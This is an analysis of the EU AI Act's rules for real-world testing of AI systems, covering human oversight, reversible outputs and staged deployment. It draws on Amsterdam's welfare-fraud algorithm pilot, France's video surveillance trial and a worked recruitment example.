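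Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, none of which was gender or nationality, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the beneficiary population.

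In what the city called the pre-pilot, it ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Lighthouse's figures for this original model show how much the result depends on the measure:

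| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share it flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the third measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It then reweighted the training data, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

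The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes how the pilot was meant to work. Every application went through Smart Check. Applications the model flagged went to an enforcement department employee, who checked whether they deserved an investigation. If so, a second enforcement employee investigated and gave an opinion, and an income department employee made the final decision. Applications without a flag went straight to the income department, whose staff could still refer them for investigation. The city also planned training and work instructions to counter automation bias.

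According to the entry, there was "no automated decision-making", which seems right for the decision on benefits. But the flag moved an application to the enforcement department without requiring a person's approval. One output can therefore operate at two levels, with an immediate automatic effect on where a file goes and an advisory effect on what happens to the applicant. A testing plan should assign a level to each effect separately. The check by the first enforcement employee was the important safeguard, because nobody can reverse a home visit.

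The register gives April to July 2023 as the pilot's planned dates, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. Lighthouse also writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two, but according to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed the same applications at the same time. This may refer to the enforcement employee's check of flagged cases, which would not have given the city an independent comparison.

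The accounts agree on the outcome. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have fixed, but found the new bias harder to explain.

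The project's manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the system was not discriminating. The team wanted perhaps twelve more months to test and refine it. In late November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that the city abandoned the whole project in autumn 2024. The city estimated its costs at €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

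Stopping the test did not make the process fair, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. This is a reasonable argument for continuing to test, but not for testing on people whom the city could investigate as a result.

It would have been more cautious to run the corrected model silently on incoming applications first. The pre-pilot apparently used applications that were already closed, and none of these accounts mentions a silent run on new ones. If experts had re-examined the files flagged in such a run, as they had before, they might well have found the new bias before anyone was investigated because of it.

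### Moving up a level

Medical researchers generally recommend increasing the outputs' effect on care in stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a silent evaluation of a locked model, which the developers no longer change, then studies of how clinicians use it, and then a randomised trial. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* would allow a real-world pilot only after the system has met its success criteria, and only with explicit human approval, limited privileges and a tested fallback.

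A provider can use this advice to make a decision for each step. It should write the thresholds into the testing plan before the first result arrives, because afterwards almost any result can look good enough. The conditions below are suggestions, since neither the Act nor official guidance sets any.

| Move | What the provider should know first | What should block the move |
|---|---|---|
| From silent running to output after the decision | The inputs arrive, and the error rate is below the threshold overall and in each group | Too many errors in any group, or a change to the model since the silent run |
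| From output after the decision to advice before it | Staff understand the outputs and can explain why they disagree | Staff cannot recognise clear mistakes even with their own decision in front of them |
| From advice to a delayed automatic effect | Overseers catch enough wrong outputs under a normal workload | Overseers miss too many, or cannot get through the queue |
| From a delayed to an immediate automatic effect | Staff have undone every type of effect in a trial run | Any harmful effect that staff could not fully undo |

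Amsterdam's corrected model would have failed the first of these checks, because the city changed it after the pre-pilot. A provider may find the rule burdensome, since it must repeat the silent run after even a small correction. It could reasonably shorten the repeat run after a minor fix, but a change meant to remove bias can alter the results for every group, so it should be followed by a full run.

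Reducing the effect that outputs may have should be much easier than increasing it. An overseer who sees a pattern of errors should be able to hide the outputs immediately and investigate afterwards.

### Law enforcement tests without consent

Under Article 60(4)(i) of the EU AI Act, a law enforcement test can go ahead without consent only if asking for it would make the test impossible, not just inconvenient. For example, if suspects knew that police were testing a system that predicts who will reoffend, they might behave differently and make the results worthless.

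In return, neither the test nor its outcome may have "any negative effect on the subjects". This is stricter than point (k). If the police arrest someone because of a wrong output and release him an hour later, they may have reversed the output, but the arrest has still harmed him.

Silent running fits this exception best. Showing the output after the decision is riskier, because an officer who has read that a suspect is dangerous may treat the suspect differently the next time they meet. The provider could reduce this risk by having someone with no role in the case compare the outputs with the decisions.

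Giving officers an output as advice before they decide seems to be ruled out wherever it could lead to a search, an arrest or closer surveillance. A provider might argue for letting officers use an output only in the suspect's favour, for example to drop a planned check. This could work, but if the officers spend the time saved on another subject, the test has had a negative effect on that person. Letting outputs take effect automatically after a delay would be lawful only if the overseers stopped every harmful output, which no provider can promise. Overseers have no chance to stop an output that takes effect immediately, so this design is allowed at most for outputs that cannot disadvantage anyone.

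The phrase "any negative effect" contains no exception for correct outputs, so it gives little support to the objection police might raise that a justified arrest is not the kind of harm the legislators had in mind. The condition is harder to apply when a silent system predicts an imminent attack, because officers may have a duty under other law to act on a credible warning, but acting on it could breach the condition. The plan should resolve this conflict, and a provider that cannot do so should test on closed cases instead.

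The exception probably would not have covered Smart Check. The Act defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences and the authorities that deal with them, and a city department checking benefit applications does not obviously fit that definition. A similar test today would need the applicants' consent, and it is doubtful that people who need the money can give it freely.

### The recruitment example

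The three-month trial described earlier is too small for some of the calculations that follow, so the example from here on is larger. A company tests its screening system with an employer that receives 40 applications a day from people who have consented to the test. The system marks each application "invite" or "reject". The test lasts 120 working days and covers 4,800 applicants. A mark is wrong if experienced recruiters with enough time to read the whole application would have decided otherwise. The system gets 10% of its marks wrong, which is 480 in total and an average of four a day. The company does not know the error rate in advance.

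The best choice for this test is advice before the decision. A recruiter sees the mark together with the full application, and no rejection goes out until the recruiter has decided. The system is meant to advise recruiters, so the company needs to know whether they notice its mistakes. Neither silent running nor showing the mark afterwards would test this. If the company only wanted to measure accuracy, it should stay with silent running, where the 480 wrong marks would harm nobody.

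Even if recruiters must decide on each mark, some applicants will probably suffer from wrong ones. If recruiters follow half of the wrong marks, 240 applicants will get the wrong result. Some of these applicants will get an interview they should not have had, possibly in place of someone else. With an immediate automatic effect, all 480 wrong marks would take effect. With a delayed effect, the outcome would depend on whether recruiters review all 40 marks every day, and the company could learn nearly everything it would learn about its advice more safely by requiring a decision each time.

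The company should first run the system silently for two weeks. This adds 400 applicants, and if the true error rate is 10%, the measured rate would probably fall between 7% and 13%. That sample is large enough to reveal a breakdown like the one Kwong and colleagues found, but not a difference between groups like the one in Amsterdam. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between rates of 13.7% and 17.7%, the company would need about 1,300 applicants in each group, which would take 65 working days if the two groups are the same size.

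The company should therefore check last year's applications for bias before the test, and check live applications around day 65. If the gap appears, the recruiters should stop seeing the marks until the company has corrected the system and run it silently again. The two silent weeks and the 120 working days take almost exactly six months, so any such interruption would require the company to notify the authority of an extension or end the test early.

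## Appointing overseers with the right skills, time and authority

In the recruitment test, applicants are protected from a wrong mark only if the recruiter can recognise it, has time to look for it and is allowed to overrule it. Point (j) of Article 60(4) of the EU AI Act makes this a legal condition by requiring both the provider and the deployer to oversee the test through people who are "suitably qualified in the relevant field" and have enough "capacity, training and authority". Article 60 does not define these terms, so most of what follows is interpretation.

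### What the wording covers

Point (j) requires effective oversight of "the testing", which is wider than the system's individual outputs. A project manager who only follows the test's progress still seems insufficient, because nobody can effectively oversee a test on real applicants if no one looks at what the system recommends about them. Employers probably more often make the opposite mistake of having recruiters check every output and assuming that this satisfies point (j), although nobody is watching the test as a whole.

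The requirement that tests be "effectively" overseen suggests that oversight must achieve a result, so naming an overseer who never opens a file is not enough. It can hardly require overseers to catch every error, since almost no system could then be tested. A reasonable reading is that they must catch enough errors, early enough, to prevent most of the harm. The provider should state in the testing plan how many errors they need to catch.

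The sentence is also slightly ambiguous about whose overseers must be qualified. The phrase "through persons who are suitably qualified" directly follows the mention of deployers, so a software company could claim that it applies only to them. The better reading is that it applies to both the company and the deployers, because a company can only oversee anything through people, and unqualified people would have trouble doing it effectively.

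"Capacity" could mean ability or time. Since "qualified" and "training" already deal with ability, the word adds little unless it includes time.

### Judging single outputs and watching the whole test

Overseeing a test involves two jobs. A reviewer judges individual outputs, as when a recruiter reads an application and decides whether its mark is right. A test supervisor monitors error rates, differences between groups, complaints and the length of the queue, and can halt the test.

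Reviewers can't easily notice patterns. If the system marks down applicants with foreign degrees, each of three recruiters may see one such rejection a week and attribute it to chance. A supervisor who sees all the marks would find the problem sooner. But the supervisor mostly sees numbers, and a system can reject the right share of applicants in every group and still reject the wrong people. In a very small test, one person could both review and supervise, but would then be checking their own work.

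The provider needs someone who can halt the test. Under Article 60(7), it must act immediately to limit the harm from a serious incident. If it can't, it must either suspend the test until it has done so or end the test. It also needs a procedure for promptly recalling the system if it ends the test. Article 60 doesn't expressly give the deployer the power to suspend the test, so the deployer should get that power by contract.

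It would be sensible to let either side halt the test alone but require both to agree before it restarts. The software company may object, with some reason, that a nervous employer could ruin the data by stopping at every oddity. But hiding the marks for one day loses only 40 of the company's 4,800 observations.

### Which field is relevant

The "relevant field" could mean the subject matter of the test, such as recruitment or radiology, or the technology. For reviewers, knowledge of the subject matter should come first. An engineer may know why the system misreads CVs with two columns, but that does not help her judge whether a warehouse manager would make a good logistics planner. A supervisor needs to know more about statistics and the system than a reviewer does, because she has to tell a real rise in the error rate from random variation.

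The text leaves room for a team whose members cover the field between them, because it refers to "persons" who must be able to perform "their tasks", and those tasks differ. Each member should still be qualified for their own part, so a skilled engineer on the team does not make up for recruiters who cannot judge an application.

How much experience is "suitable" depends on the test. Unlike radiologists, who are licensed, recruiters usually have no protected title, so the employer has to rely on their experience. In the example, the judgement of experienced recruiters defines a right answer, so the reviewers should be roughly as experienced. If the employer uses trainees, it will not know whether the system or the trainee is wrong when they disagree.

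### The rules for clinical investigations

EU law set qualifications for people who run medical device tests before it did so for people who oversee AI tests. The Medical Devices Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, covers clinical investigations, which are studies that test a device on people. Under Article 62(6), the investigator must practise a profession that the Member State recognises as qualifying for the role, based on scientific knowledge and experience in patient care. Other staff must be suitably qualified, by education, training or experience, in the relevant medical field and in clinical research methodology.

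The device rule is worded much like point (j), but it names two fields instead of one. The legislators probably wanted a phrase in the AI Act that would fit everything from exam marking to border control, though a provider could conclude from the difference that overseers under the Act need not know how to run a study. Either way, the device rule is a good model, because a test team without anyone who understands study methods will struggle to produce the "reliable and robust data" that the Act's definition of a real-world test calls for.

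Device law also covers monitoring in more detail. Under Article 72, the sponsor (the body responsible for the investigation) must ensure adequate monitoring. It decides how much is adequate based on factors including the study's objective, its methods and how far it departs from normal clinical practice. Annex XV requires a monitor who is independent of the site. The monitor checks whether the site follows the plan but does not supervise each treatment.

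Article 60 does not mention an independent monitor, which is a weakness because the employer's recruiters and the software company's engineers may all want the test to succeed. The parties could still appoint one. For example, someone from the employer's audit department could spend about two hours every two weeks comparing 20 logged decisions with the original applications.

Point (j) is also stricter because it requires time and authority, which Article 62(6) does not mention. A hospital that tests an AI device under both laws should not assume that an investigator's professional standing is enough, because a consultant radiologist with 200 scans to read in a morning is well qualified but has no time to oversee the test.

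### The French video surveillance trial

France has tested human oversight on a larger scale. A law of 19 May 2023 allowed police forces and transport companies to run software on live images from security cameras at major sporting, recreational and cultural events, including the 2024 Olympics. The software scanned for up to eight types of event, such as an abandoned object, a person in a prohibited area or a dangerously dense crowd, and alerted an operator. The law banned facial recognition, required permanent human control and prohibited decisions about anyone based solely on an alert.

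The Comité d'évaluation's official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), covers about 800 cameras at some 70 sites. The users were the Paris police prefecture, the railway company SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP and the city of Cannes. They supplied the figures and had representatives on the committee, alongside its independent members.

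The trial took place under national law before Article 60 applied, and the committee thought the software was probably not a high-risk system. The trial is still useful here because the operators had to decide whether the software was right about each alert, which is much the same job that reviewers do in an Article 60 test.

An alert identified the camera and the type of event, but nothing in the image showed what had triggered it. Operators had to find the cause themselves, often by checking neighbouring cameras. SNCF preferred this because it did not want the software to influence operators' judgement, while RATP would have liked the image to show the cause. RATP's operators worked in a separate room, checked doubtful cases in pairs and passed anything serious to the security control room, which decided whether to send someone.

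The share of false alerts varied widely:

| User and period | Type of event | Alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Person in a prohibited area | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| RATP, Olympics | Dense crowd | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| SNCF, 56 days in total | Person in a prohibited area | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| SNCF, 56 days in total | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 | 67% |
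| Police prefecture, Paralympics | Dense crowd | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| Police prefecture, Paralympics | Movement in the wrong direction | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Police prefecture, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Police prefecture, Paralympics | Sudden crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Cannes, film festival | All types | 37,194 | No figure | No figure |

Abandoned objects caused the most trouble. The software mistook benches, cleaning machines and puddles for luggage, and sometimes people who were sitting still.

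Even correct alerts were often useless. During the Olympics, 81 of SNCF's 102 correct alerts about abandoned objects concerned cleaning or maintenance equipment. RATP's operators received 2,085 alerts in the same period, and only 14 went to the control room.

Some of the official figures are inconsistent. In one place, the evaluation gives 1,569 as the total number of RATP's Olympic alerts, but that is the number of correct alerts. The committee counted 62 cases that RATP's operators passed to the control room over the whole trial, a few of which led to an intervention, whereas RATP refers to 62 interventions. The evaluation also reports that more than 80% of SNCF's Olympic alerts were correct, but if SNCF's 56-day totals include the Olympics, as they appear to, the true share was at most about 78%.

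In Cannes, the software raised far more alarms than people could handle. During the festival in May 2024, it raised one about every 30 seconds, day and night, for 13 days. One municipal police officer was on duty per shift and had to keep a register by hand. The officers processed 25,639 alarms, but almost a third of the total went unprocessed. None of the alarms required anyone to go to the scene. The officers found the system unsustainable, even "discouraging".

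For later events, the city and its supplier raised the alert thresholds, chose better-placed cameras and introduced an electronic register. The officers became much more positive. But higher thresholds also make it easier to miss real events, and the users in the trial rarely checked for missed events, so it is hard to tell whether oversight in Cannes improved or only became more comfortable.

At SNCF, eight operators received an average of 28 alerts a day, and the company needed no extra staff. One operator said the false alerts did not bother him because he always understood what caused them. Five of the six operators who answered an internal survey wanted the trials to continue.

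In Cannes, only municipal police officers could legally use the software, so the city could not appoint its regular video operators, who knew the cameras well. The committee saw an argument for this rule, since watching the screens can lead to the use of force and to evidence in court. But point (j) requires overseers to have the skill to do the job, which official status does not guarantee.

Training was mostly brief. RATP gave operators about an hour on the software, and the police prefecture gave them two. SNCF gave three two-hour modules, including one on ethics that it chose to add, and Cannes held a full day of training before each event. The prefecture trained fewer than ten operators for the Olympics because preparing for the Games took priority. It later acknowledged that its officers had not fully adopted the software by then.

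The operators had too little authority to deal with repeated false alerts. If a camera kept producing them, the operators could not switch off the analysis unless a representative of the interior ministry was present. Restricting access to the settings made sense, because an operator who can redraw a detection zone could use it to target particular people. In an Article 60 test, the provider can meet both needs by letting reviewers pause the outputs but not change the settings.

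The trial ended on 31 March 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. A report by the upper house, the Sénat, found the results too limited to justify making the system permanent or abandoning it, but gave several reasons to extend the trial. The Assemblée nationale has since considered a new trial as part of a bill for the 2030 Winter Games. Anyone citing the French system as current practice should check whether that bill became law and what end date it sets.

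### Evidence for each requirement

Under Article 60(6), market surveillance authorities must have the power to request information and to carry out unannounced inspections, on site or remotely. The provider and the employer should therefore be able to prove on any day of the test that they meet point (j). The Act does not prescribe the evidence, but the following would be a reasonable start:

| Requirement | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
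|---|---|---|
| Suitably qualified | Licences or relevant experience on file, matched to each person's task | A job title |
| Training | A record of training on this system's known errors, with a short test | A general course on AI |
| Capacity | A roster with protected hours and a named deputy | A promise to review outputs alongside normal work |
| Authority | A signed letter that lets the person overrule an output or halt the test without asking | An override that needs a manager's approval |
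| Effective oversight | A log of disagreements and halts, with reasons | A log without a single disagreement |

In the recruitment test, the system gets about 20 marks wrong in a five-day week, so reviewers who log no disagreements with it are almost certainly missing errors.

The software company can train the recruiters using errors from the two weeks of silent running before the test. With 400 applications and an error rate of 10%, it will have about 40 wrong marks to show them. Seeing that the system penalises a gap for parental leave is more useful to them than an hour of instruction on the controls. If the company changes the system, it needs to update the training too.

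A general course would not be enough, because point (j) still requires overseers to have the necessary training. The EU has relaxed its general rule in Article 4 of the AI Act, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. They now only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. According to Recital 8 of the amending regulation, the old rule was unsuitable for some organisations and a burden on smaller ones.

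An overseer's formal authority is worth little if using it damages their career. The Act does not expressly protect overseers from this, so the employer should do so in the appointment letter. It should also not base performance reviews or bonuses on how many marks overseers overrule or how fast they read. An employer may reasonably worry that a recruiter will overrule the system on a whim. It can ask for reasons and discuss them afterwards, but the recruiter's decision should stand unless someone who has read the whole application changes it.

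Likewise, a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date should not be the only person at the software company who can halt the test.

### How many people the recruitment test needs

If a recruiter needs six minutes to read an application, compare it with the mark and decide, the 40 applications that arrive each day take four hours. Few people can do this carefully all day, so this estimate allows each reviewer five hours a day. In theory, one reviewer is enough, with an hour to spare.

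That person will sometimes be away. If leave, illness and other duties take up 15 of the 120 working days, 600 applications will arrive when nobody is there to review them.

Applications also tend to come in bunches. Suppose 80 arrive on the last day before a deadline. One reviewer can read 50 of them that day, but with only one spare hour a day after that, she will need three more days for the other 30. If her manager insists that she finish all 80 the same day, she will have less than four minutes for each.

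The employer may also want a colleague to read the applications that recruiters propose to reject, because a wrongly rejected applicant gets no further chance to make an impression. The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification. If the recruiters propose to reject half the applicants, the colleague has to read 20 applications on an ordinary day, which takes two hours.

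| Situation | First readings | Second readings | Total | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 applications, one reading | 4 hours | None | 4 hours | 1 |
| 40 applications, second reading of rejections | 4 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours | 2 |
| 80 applications, one reading | 8 hours | None | 8 hours | 2 |
| 80 applications, second reading of rejections | 8 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours | 3 |
| 40 applications at one minute each | 40 minutes | None | 40 minutes | 1 |

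Three trained reviewers are therefore a sensible minimum. They would not be busy all day, but with only two, a single illness would stop the second readings. If one of the three is away on a peak day, two hours of work will wait until the next morning. The readings take 720 hours over the whole test, excluding supervisors' time.

If the average review time falls to one minute, the reviewers are probably just approving the marks, because hardly anyone can read a full application that fast. The employer saves 400 hours on first readings over the test and may well count this as a benefit of the system, but in the worst case all four wrong marks a day take effect. The system is then making the decisions, even though the log shows the recruiter's name.

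A careful review can be fast. A recruiter can take only seconds to reject an applicant who lacks a legally required licence. The supervisor should therefore treat a drop in reading time as a reason to look more closely. For example, the plan could require the supervisor to check a sample of decisions if the median reading time falls below three minutes on two consecutive days, and to hide the marks if the reviewers have stopped reading.

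The employer should also decide in advance how to handle staff shortages. Applicants can usually wait another day for an answer, so it is better to let the queue grow than to have overseers read faster.

### The agreement between the provider and the deployer

Before signing the agreement that Article 60(4)(h) requires, the software company must tell the employer everything relevant to its decision to take part. This should include the error rate in the silent run, the known types of error, the hours that reviewing will take and the number of trained reviewers the employer will need.

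The agreement must aim to ensure compliance with the testing rules in the AI Act and in other applicable EU and national law, so it should also deal with data protection and employment law. The Act does not list the oversight tasks. A sensible division for the recruitment test would be:

| Task | Software company | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing applications | Trains the reviewers on known errors | Appoints three reviewers and protects their hours |
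| Watching the whole test | Monitors the system's marks, overall and by group | Tracks the queue, reading times and complaints |
| Halting the test | Can switch the system off at any time | Can hide the marks without the company's help |
| Repairing faults | Has an engineer on call, with a fixed response time | Reports faults through a named contact |
| Keeping records | Logs every mark and gives each reviewer a personal login | Records each decision and the reasons for it |
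| Serious incidents | Reports to the authority and limits the harm or suspends the test | Informs the company immediately |

The French trial shows why such details belong in the contract. In Cannes, the supplier had not planned for personal logins, so the officers had none during the festival. At a later marathon, the software confused the permitted direction of movement with the prohibited one, and the supplier did not fix the fault before the race ended. RATP complained that it had to deal with its supplier through the interior ministry and would have preferred a direct contract. In the recruitment test, a one-week response time would let about 20 more wrong marks through.

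The agreement can divide the work, but each side still has its own duty under point (j). If the employer's recruiters stop reading the applications, the software company cannot rely on the contract alone, because the reading times would have alerted a competent supervisor. The company should therefore have access to those times. The employer should not accept a discount that depends on how often its recruiters follow the marks.

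The contract also has to cover staff changes. If a reviewer leaves and the remaining two cannot keep up, the employer should hide the marks until it has trained a replacement.

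## Making outputs possible to disregard and to reverse

A recruiter who spots a wrong mark in time can disregard it. If the employer has already acted on the mark, someone has to reverse the consequences. Point (k) of Article 60(4) requires both to be possible, so a test needs effective arrangements for each. The Act doesn't define "disregarded" or "reversed", and much of what follows is interpretation.

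### How "or" became "and"

The European Commission's original proposal for the Act had no article on real-world tests. France added one in March 2022, when it held the rotating presidency of the Council, which represents the national governments. Its draft only required that outputs "can be effectively reversed or disregarded" (Council of the EU, *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil*, 2022). The governments kept the "or" in their common position of 6 December 2022. The wording does not seem to have been controversial, since their representatives had unanimously agreed on 18 November to send the text forward without changes (Council of the EU, 2022).

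The wording changed from "or" to "and" in October 2023, while the Council was preparing to negotiate with the European Parliament. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) prints the 2022 text next to a new compromise with the words "reversed and disregarded". The presidency listed the safeguards it had added to win Parliament's agreement, including the authority's approval and the six-month limit, but did not list or explain this change. The compromise made the same change in the article on informed consent, but the legislators later restored "or" there, so the final Act has "and" in point (k) and "or" in Article 61(1)(d).

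The "and" in point (k) seems deliberate, although a provider could argue that it is an accident because nobody explained it and the next article has "or". Recital 141 also has "and", and the French and German texts follow the English in both articles, with "and" in point (k) and "or" in Article 61(1)(d). The difference also makes sense, because a provider has to prepare for both situations, whereas an applicant usually has reason to ask for only one. She can ask the recruiter to disregard the mark before the recruiter decides, or ask the employer to reverse it afterwards.

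The better reading of "and" is that people must be able to disregard every output before it takes effect, and to reverse it if it does. This reading still works when a recruiter disregards an output, because there is then nothing to reverse. The provider might also say that "and" is satisfied if people can disregard some outputs and reverse others. That is grammatical, but it would give "and" the same meaning as the "or" that the legislators replaced.

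Under the 2022 wording, a company could have let its system send out rejections immediately and promised to reopen any that were wrong, or let recruiters overrule the system's marks but treated every rejection as final. Neither arrangement is enough under the current wording, which requires that outputs can be both disregarded and reversed.

The French draft of March 2022 also required the provider to design the test to cause "as little inconvenience as possible", define the likely inconvenience in the plan, and monitor it. The governments dropped this condition before December 2022. Under the final Act, the provider only has to tell subjects about possible inconvenience, so they depend more on point (k) for protection.

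### Whether reversing covers the effects

Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant because of a wrong mark, and the software company later deletes the mark from its database. On a narrow reading, the company has reversed the output and need do nothing about the rejection. The text of the EU AI Act gives this reading some support. Point (k) mentions only predictions, recommendations and decisions, while point (i), on law enforcement tests without consent, refers to any "negative effect on the subjects". This suggests that the legislators left effects out of point (k) deliberately. Article 60(9) also makes the provider liable for damage, so one could argue that compensation covers any harm that remains after the output is reversed.

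The language versions of the EU AI Act (2024) support different readings. The French text has "infirmées et ignorées", and *infirmer* means to refute or, for a court, to overturn a judgment, so a lawyer could say that the company overturns a mark simply by declaring it wrong. The German text uses *rückgängig machen*, to undo, which fits a rejection better than a database entry. All official language versions of EU law have equal authority, so where they differ, the Court of Justice looks at the purpose and structure of the rules.

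The purpose of the guarantees favours the wider reading. Recital 141 justifies them by "the possible consequences of such testing on individuals", and deleting a mark does nothing about those consequences. The narrow reading would also make "reversed" almost redundant, because an employer that stops using a mark is already disregarding it.

Under Article 59, when a company uses a regulatory sandbox to process personal data collected for another purpose, the processing must not lead to measures or decisions that affect the people concerned. The same ban in Article 60 would have forced every real-world test to run silently. The legislators instead let outputs affect subjects provided the outputs can be reversed, which protects subjects only if reversing the outputs also undoes their effects.

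The duty can hardly cover every consequence. An applicant who is told she was rejected may cancel a planned move to the city, and no employer can undo that. A workable version of the duty would cover only what the provider and the deployer did because of the output, and what others did after receiving it from them. If the employer passes its rejections to a recruitment agency, the duty would cover the agency's records.

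The word "effectively" rules out arrangements that exist only on paper. The French *effectivement* can also mean "in fact", which supports this reading. A reversal that takes four weeks is useless to an applicant if the employer fills the post after three. If only one engineer at the software company can restore a deleted application, the employer cannot effectively reverse the deletion while that engineer is on holiday.

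### What disregarding an output takes

Recruiters can disregard a mark only if they could do their work without it. Besides the skill and time that point (j) requires, they need the complete application, just as a radiologist needs a copy of the scan without the system's markings. In the recruitment test, the six minutes for each application already include reading all of it, so the recruiters could work at nearly the same pace with no marks. An employer that had cut its team because the system would do the sorting could not keep up that pace without them.

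The employer can check this by hiding the marks for one day a month. If the queue grows on those days, the recruiters have come to depend on the system. Over six such days, the company would lose 240 of its 4,800 observations, but it would gain some decisions made without the marks to compare with the others.

The second condition is that no default puts the output into effect. A decision box pre-filled with "reject" is such a default, and so is a button that approves 40 marks at once. The order of a list is a less obvious one. Suppose the system puts the applications it marks "reject" at the bottom, and the recruiter reads from the top until she has filled ten interview slots. The applicants at the bottom then miss out without anyone having read their applications or decided to reject them. The employer should therefore list applications in order of arrival and keep a vacancy open until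 a recruiter has recorded a decision on every application.

Overruling the system should also take no more effort than agreeing with it. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes two minutes of typing, a tired recruiter with 20 applications left has a reason to agree. The company still needs to know why recruiters disagree, so it can ask for a one-line reason for every decision, which also shows why they agree.

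An output becomes harder to disregard as more people see it. If a recruiter invites an applicant marked "reject", a hiring manager who notices the mark may go into the interview with doubts. In this test, only the recruiter who makes the first decision and the test supervisors need to see the mark.

### Reversing an output step by step

The Act does not set out a procedure for reversing outputs. The procedure below would suit the recruitment test and, with the records renamed, should suit most tests in which each output concerns one person.

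1. Log every output, together with the time, the version of the system, the application it concerned and everyone who received it. The log must include exports and emails, because a spreadsheet on a manager's laptop will otherwise survive the correction. It should also let staff search by fault. If an engineer discovers that the system misreads CVs with two columns, the company has to find every applicant who used that layout.

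2. Keep the prior state. Staff need the original application, its status before the mark, and the vacancies for which the applicant was in the running. If the software overwrites "under review" with "rejected", they may have to reconstruct all this from memory.

3. Treat the effects as provisional for as long as possible. The applicant stays in the running, and the employer does not give the post to anyone else. This step is the most expensive one, but without it the others may come too late.

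4. Have a person decide afresh without seeing the output. That person should not see the first recruiter's decision either, since the mark may have shaped it. In the recruitment test, one recruiter makes the first decision and a colleague reads the proposed rejections, so the third reviewer is free to take the new decision. This is another reason to have three.

5. Correct the downstream records. These include the interview list, the employer's pool of candidates for later vacancies and anything an agency has received. If the software company trains the next version of its system on the recruiters' decisions, it has to correct the training data too, or the system will learn from the mistake. The original mark should stay in the test log with a note that staff reversed it, because deleting it would make the system look more accurate than it was.

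6. Tell the applicant what happened and what the new decision is. If she never heard about the rejection, a short message is enough. If she did, she needs to know quickly, before she gives up on the post.

7. Confirm completion. Someone who did not carry out the reversal should go through the recipients in the log, check that each record is right, and make sure that a successful applicant actually has an interview slot.

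Even if the fresh decision is another rejection, the employer has reversed the output, because the applicant has received a decision that did not depend on the system. If the system wrongly marked someone "invite" and the employer has already invited him, cancelling the interview would punish him for the system's mistake. Point (k) requires only that reversal be possible, so the employer can keep his interview and offer an additional one to anyone he displaced.

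### What subjects can ask for

Often only the applicant knows that something has gone wrong. Under Article 61(1)(d), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, subjects must be told before they join how to request "the reversal or the disregarding" of outputs. This information must be concise, clear, relevant and understandable, and subjects must receive a copy of their dated consent.

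The Act requires contact details for the provider or its legal representative, but in a recruitment test the employer is the one that can reopen a rejection. The information given to applicants should therefore also name a contact at the employer, and the employer's agreement with the software company should oblige the company to forward requests within a day. Applicants receive this information weeks before they might need it, so the employer should repeat it in the message that tells them the outcome.

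The Act does not expressly give subjects a right to have an output disregarded or reversed when they request it. Article 61(1)(c) refers to the subjects' "rights", such as the right to refuse to take part, whereas point (d) refers only to "arrangements for requesting". The German text uses *beantragt*, which means applying for something that someone else decides on. Article 61 sets no deadline for answering a request and provides no appeal.

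Even so, an employer that refused every request without looking at it could hardly claim that people can effectively reverse the outputs. Articles 60 and 61 together seem best read as entitling the applicant to have a person consider her request and answer it while a reversal could still help her. They do not entitle her to an interview, because the person who rereads her application may find that the rejection was right.

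Requests to disregard a mark should always succeed if they arrive before the recruiter decides. The applicant could get much the same result by withdrawing from the test. Since she may do that without detriment, the employer would have to judge her application without the system anyway.

The employer in the example also has enough reviewer time to grant every request for a fresh reading. If recruiters reject 20 applicants on an ordinary day and all of them ask, the extra readings take two hours, and the three reviewers have nine hours to spare.

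EU data protection law gives people a firmer right, but in fewer situations. When Article 22 of the GDPR allows a solely automated decision with significant effects because of a contract or the person's explicit consent, that person has the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. A human must then consider the case, but need not change the result. Article 22 would at first sight not apply to recommendations that a recruiter reviews, but point (k) of the AI Act covers them too.

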